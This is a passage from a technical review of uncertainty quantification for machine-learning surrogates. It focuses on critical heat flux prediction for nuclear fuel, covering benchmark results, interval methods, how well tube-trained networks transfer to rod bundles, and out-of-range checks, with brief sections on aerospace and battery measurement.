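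That is twice as many as the 59 runs that would have given a limit directly, even without counting the runs used to train the surrogate. A surrogate therefore saves no simulator runs when an engineer needs a single 95/95 limit for one design. It can help when the engineer wants to know which inputs matter most, find the worst conditions, or estimate events much rarer than 1 in 20. But changing the design or input distribution can change the residual errors, and then $E$ requires new simulator runs.

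### Critical heat flux

The most developed nuclear example is critical heat flux, the heat flow per unit area at which boiling water stops cooling a hot surface properly. This happens when bubbles merge into an insulating layer on the surface, if there is little steam, or when the surface's water film dries out, if there is a lot. In both cases the metal heats up quickly, and in a reactor the fuel's metal cladding may fail.

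Engineers divide the predicted critical heat flux by the actual heat flux at the same place, and this ratio must stay above 1 by a margin. If tests show, at the 95/95 level, that the predicted critical heat flux is at most 1.15 times the measured critical heat flux, the ratio must stay above 1.15. A model that lowered this limit to 1.08 would allow about 6% more heat at the same level of safety, so accurate predictions also have commercial value.

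No practical simulator predicts critical heat flux from first principles, so the networks learn from experiments and stand in for expensive tests. The usual reference is the 2006 Groeneveld lookup table, built from 24,579 measurements in evenly heated vertical tubes. The NRC released the measurements in 2019. *Data Collection with Non-Uniform Axial Power* (2025) notes that many machine-learning studies had separately used limited or proprietary data, so a shared benchmark was needed.

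The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency set up that benchmark. *Critical Heat Flux (CHF) Benchmark Exercise* (Le Corre, Delipei and colleagues, 2025) reports on 48 models, 30 of them neural networks, from 31 institutions. The organisers tested the models on 560 measurements that the participants had not seen, about 250 of which lay outside the range of the public data.

| Test data | Best models' error compared with the lookup table's |
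|---|---|
| Public data | 3 to 5 times lower |
| Unseen data, inside the public range | 2 to 3 times lower |
| Unseen data, tubes wider than 16 mm | Up to 2 times lower |
| Unseen data, very fast flow | No comparison possible |

All models got worse outside the range, as expected, and in wide tubes the neural networks got worse than the models based on decision trees. Le Corre and colleagues also varied one input at a time and found that the models disagreed widely wherever there were no data, even inside the overall range.

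These results concern single predictions without intervals. OECD/NEA's *Task Force on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* lists uncertainty as a main goal of the second phase. That phase also adds ring-shaped channels, uneven heating and, later, bundles of fuel rods. Participants in its first part are scheduled to submit results in September 2027.

In the first phase, the NRC entered a neural network and the French nuclear safety authority entered a tree-based model. An NRC employee also co-authored the review by Wu, Moloko and colleagues. Taking part gives the two regulators first-hand experience of such models, but it does not mean they have approved any of them. According to the review, the NRC is still considering questions of machine-learning quality, such as reproducibility and use in new conditions.

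### Intervals for tube experiments

Several groups have tested intervals on the tube data without waiting for the second phase. *Learning Complex Physical Regimes via Coverage-oriented Uncertainty Quantification* (Cazzola, Ghione and colleagues, 2026) compares most of the methods from earlier sections on 22,872 of the measurements, with a coverage target of 95%. Half-widths and errors are relative.

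| Method | Root-mean-square error | Average half-width | Test coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal, fixed width | 10.1% | 31.4% | 93.1% |
| Conformal, variable width | 10.1% | 22.8% | 96.9% |
| Network with a variance output | 10.8% | 20.8% | 97.2% |
| Network trained to output its own limits | 10.1% | 24.0% | 96.0% |
| Bayesian network with a variance output | 11.1% | 17.5% | 95.6% |

The lookup table's error on the benchmark data is 36%, so every method is far more accurate. The fixed-width interval is ±302 kW/m² for every prediction. The measured values run from 50 to over 16,000 kW/m², so the interval is hardly useful at the low end. Cazzola and colleagues attribute its low coverage to the fixed width, but conformal coverage does not depend on adapting the width. Chance is a simpler explanation, because with 300 calibration points the coverage has a standard deviation of about 1.3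 percentage points. The calibration points also came from the training set, and if the network had learned from them, their errors would be too small.

In the Bayesian network, the standard deviation was 2.2% for model uncertainty and 8.6% for the scatter learned from the data, or 8.9% combined. An interval based on model uncertainty alone would be about ±4% and, if the errors were Gaussian, would contain the measured value only about 37% of the time. The actual root-mean-square error of 11.1% is higher than 8.9% even though the coverage is right, which suggests that the few misses tend to be large.

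The intervals were widest at moderate steam content, where one failure mechanism gives way to the other. There the half-width of the variable conformal interval sometimes exceeded 100% of the prediction. An engineer can't claim much margin from such a prediction, but an interval that wide is appropriate if the measurements scatter that much.

None of these intervals is a 95/95 limit, and the conformal ones have 95% coverage only on average. With 300 calibration errors, the ordinary conformal rule uses the 15th largest as the half-width, but 95% confidence of at least 95% coverage requires the ninth largest. A one-sided limit would also suit the purpose better, because only an overestimate of the critical heat flux is dangerous.

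### An ensemble that trusted its base formula

*Physics-Based Hybrid Machine Learning for Critical Heat Flux Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification* (Furlong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) covers only the cases in which the water film dries out. It compares ensembles of 20 networks, Bayesian networks and deep Gaussian processes (several Gaussian processes in sequence), trained on either 7,350 measurements or nine. Some of the models are hybrids, in which a network learns to correct an older formula's prediction. The table shows the hybrids based on the Biasi formula, a standard correlation fitted to tube experiments.

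| Method | Training points | Root-mean-square error | Average stated standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 7,350 | 2.8% | 1.3% |
| Bayesian network | 7,350 | 4.1% | 3.9% |
| Deep Gaussian process | 7,350 | 5.8% | 1.8% |
| Ensemble | 9 | 8.8% | 1.9% |
| Bayesian network | 9 | 13.1% | 12.1% |
| Deep Gaussian process | 9 | 15.7% | 8.8% |

The ensemble was the most accurate in both cases, but its stated uncertainty was less than half its actual error with plenty of data and about a fifth with nine data points. With so few points, the networks learn very little, and the prediction is close to the formula's own. Every network corrects the same formula and shares its error, so their disagreement doesn't measure that error.

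The Bayesian network's stated uncertainty looks much better by this comparison. However, a few large errors raise its root-mean-square error. The calibration curves give such errors less weight, and they show that the network was too cautious with nine points. Its average error with nine points was 9.6%, compared with 6.9% for the formula alone, 6.1% for the hybrid ensemble and 35% for an ensemble without the formula.

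### Two ways to measure the same error

With 7,350 points, the hybrid ensemble had an average error of 1.8%, compared with 6.6% for the network of Cazzola and colleagues. Much of that gap probably comes from the inputs. Furlong, Zhao and colleagues gave their models the temperature condition of the water entering the tube, while Cazzola and colleagues used the steam content at the outlet, which depends on the heat flux.

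A simplified formula shows why this matters. Suppose the critical heat flux is $a - bx$, where $x$ is the steam content at the outlet, and that heating raises the steam content according to $x = x_0 + kq$, where $q$ is the heat flux. Now let the formula's constant be too high by $\delta$. If the engineer enters the measured steam content, the predicted flux is too high by $\delta$. If the engineer starts from the inlet condition and solves the two equations together, the answer is

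$$q = \frac{a + \delta - b x_0}{1 + bk}$$

and the error is only $\delta/(1+bk)$. With $bk = 4$, a 10% error becomes a 2% error, although the formula is the same. The higher predicted flux implies more steam, and more steam lowers the prediction again.

Published errors can differ greatly for this reason. The Bowring formula, another standard correlation, had an average error of 6.8% in the 2025 dryout study, which solved both equations together. A later study that entered the local steam content directly found an average error of 100% and a median of 33%. The later study also included conditions outside the formula's range of validity, so the method explains only part of the difference. Regulators need to know which quantity a reported "2% error" refers to.

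### From tubes to fuel bundles

That later study is the most direct test of how these networks perform outside the laboratory. Reactor fuel consists of bundles of rods, and water flows and mixes in the channels between them. Furlong, de Melo Monteiro and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of Machine Learning–Based Critical Heat Flux Models*, put networks trained only on tubes into CTF, a code that calculates the flow in each channel, and compared the predictions with 4,863 experiments on square bundles. They left out networks that need the inlet condition, because mixing between channels breaks the link between inlet and outlet.

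| Method | Median error, tubes | Median error, bundles | Within 25% of measurement, tubes | Within 25%, bundles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 11.9% | 23.5% | 78% | 54% |
| Network | 5.4% | 18.3% | 94% | 68% |
| Network correcting the table | 5.1% | 21.8% | 94% | 57% |
| The same, without heated length | 6.9% | 15.5% | 88% | 71% |

The networks beat the lookup table on bundles as well as on tubes. But a band of ±25% that contained 94% of the plain network's tube results contained only 68% of its bundle results, so an interval calibrated on tubes would have been badly wrong on bundles. The best model on tubes ranked fifth of six networks on bundles by median error, so tube tests were a poor guide to choosing a network for bundles. Most predictions were too low, which is the safe direction.

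Part of the increase comes from the flow code. The engineer must choose a coefficient for how strongly water mixes between channels, and in one bundle the choice changed the ratio of critical to actual heat flux by more than 45%. For the network, this is input uncertainty, which the methods in earlier sections can propagate. Furlong, de Melo Monteiro and colleagues took the coefficient from a published formula so that all the methods they compared received the same inputs, and they did not propagate its uncertainty.

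A network trained on tube data also learned from measured inputs, so its variance output already includes some of the noise in those measurements. Adding a propagated variance for the reactor's flow conditions would count that noise twice, as described earlier.

### Aircraft structures and battery measurements

Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues say that an overall error figure is not enough to certify a surrogate in aerospace. For example, they say an engineer estimating the probability that stress causes a failure wants an error estimate for each part of the aircraft.

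The number of runs this takes depends on what the parts are. If they are 20 ranges of flight conditions, each needs its own 59 held-out cases for a 95/95 limit, or 1,180 in all. If they are 20 places on the structure, one simulator run gives the stress in all of them. Then 117 runs are enough for 95% confidence that all 20 limits hold at once, because $0.95^{117}$ is just below 0.25%, the failure probability allowed for each limit. The ACAS Xu proofs described earlier are a different kind of evidence, since they cover every input in a range but concern only the network's own output.

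Measurement science, by contrast, starts with known input uncertainty. Thompson and McCrory, whose exact formulas appear in an earlier section, generally prefer formulas to sampling because formulas are more accurate, make it clear where the uncertainty comes from and are easier to reproduce. The gain in reproducibility is modest, since an analyst can make sampling repeatable by recording the random seed.

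| Work | Doubt about the inputs | The network's own error | Comparison with experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery health, Thompson and McCrory | Propagated | Left out | Left out |
| Heat flux in tubes, Cazzola and colleagues | Included only at laboratory levels | Included | Included, for tubes |
| Heat flux in bundles, Furlong, de Melo Monteiro and colleagues | Fixed at one value | Part of the measured total | Total error, without intervals |

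None of the three rows has a full entry in every column. To get a complete interval for a bundle, a reactor operator would have to combine the propagation in the first row with the learned scatter in the second, then calibrate the result on bundle experiments like those in the third.

Thompson and McCrory say that the EU's AI Act "indirectly mandates uncertainty quantification" because it requires transparency and risk management. These general requirements do not specify which errors an interval must include. The Act's duties for high-risk systems affect a surrogate only if it is part of such a system. An amendment has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

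### Outside the tested range

Older formulas come with a stated range of validity. Furlong, Zhao and colleagues, for instance, removed every measurement outside the ranges of their two formulas before they started. A network returns a number for any input, so someone has to define its range of validity.

The simplest check is whether each input falls within the range of its training values. In the bundle study, 67% of the cases passed. A stricter check is whether the case lies inside the convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains all the training points. If the wide tubes in the training data all had slow flow, a wide channel with fast flow would pass the first check but fail the second. In the bundle study, 49% of the cases were inside the hull, and 36% were when the networks also used the heated length. Both figures may be slightly low because the hull came from a subset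 of the tube data.

Checking that an input lies inside the hull is not enough, because the hull can contain large gaps, and the benchmark models disagreed in such gaps. The typical bundle case was also about 29 times as far from the nearest tube measurement as tube measurements were from each other. The diameter, which caused most of the mismatch, also has a different meaning in each setting. For a tube it is the actual diameter, and for a bundle it is an equivalent value calculated from the shape of the channel. A bundle channel with an equivalent diameter of 12 mm therefore passes every numerical check, although the network was never trained on a channel of that shape.

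When a case fails the check, one option is to withhold the prediction. Cazzola and colleagues flagged 598 of one network's predictions (2.6%) as unreliable because the predicted upper limit was lower than the prediction. That check catches contradictory outputs but not wrong predictions made with high confidence.

Another is to fall back on the simulator, which limits how much time the surrogate can save. If a share $p$ of cases goes to the simulator, the calculation can be at most $1/p$ times as fast as using the simulator throughout. With the overlap seen in the bundle study, the range check would limit the speedup to a factor of 3 and the hull check to a factor of 2. In a propagation, the simulator also has to run the rejected samples, because discarding them would remove the unusual inputs, which often produce the extreme outputs. Such losses can be uneven, as in the bundle study, where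 CTF failed to converge on 72 of 4,935 cases and about 85% of the failures were at low flow.

For critical heat flux, the fallback is usually an older formula or the lookup table. The table has the advantage of a longer record of use, but its median error on bundles was 23.5%, compared with 15.5% for the best network.

The third option is to keep checking the surrogate while it is in use. If the true coverage of a 95% interval has fallen to 85%, a random check of 59 cases will find about nine misses on average instead of three. This works well for a surrogate of a simulator, because the engineer can run the simulator again. It doesn't work for critical heat flux in an operating reactor, because the prediction is used to keep the reactor below that flux, so the true value is never observed.
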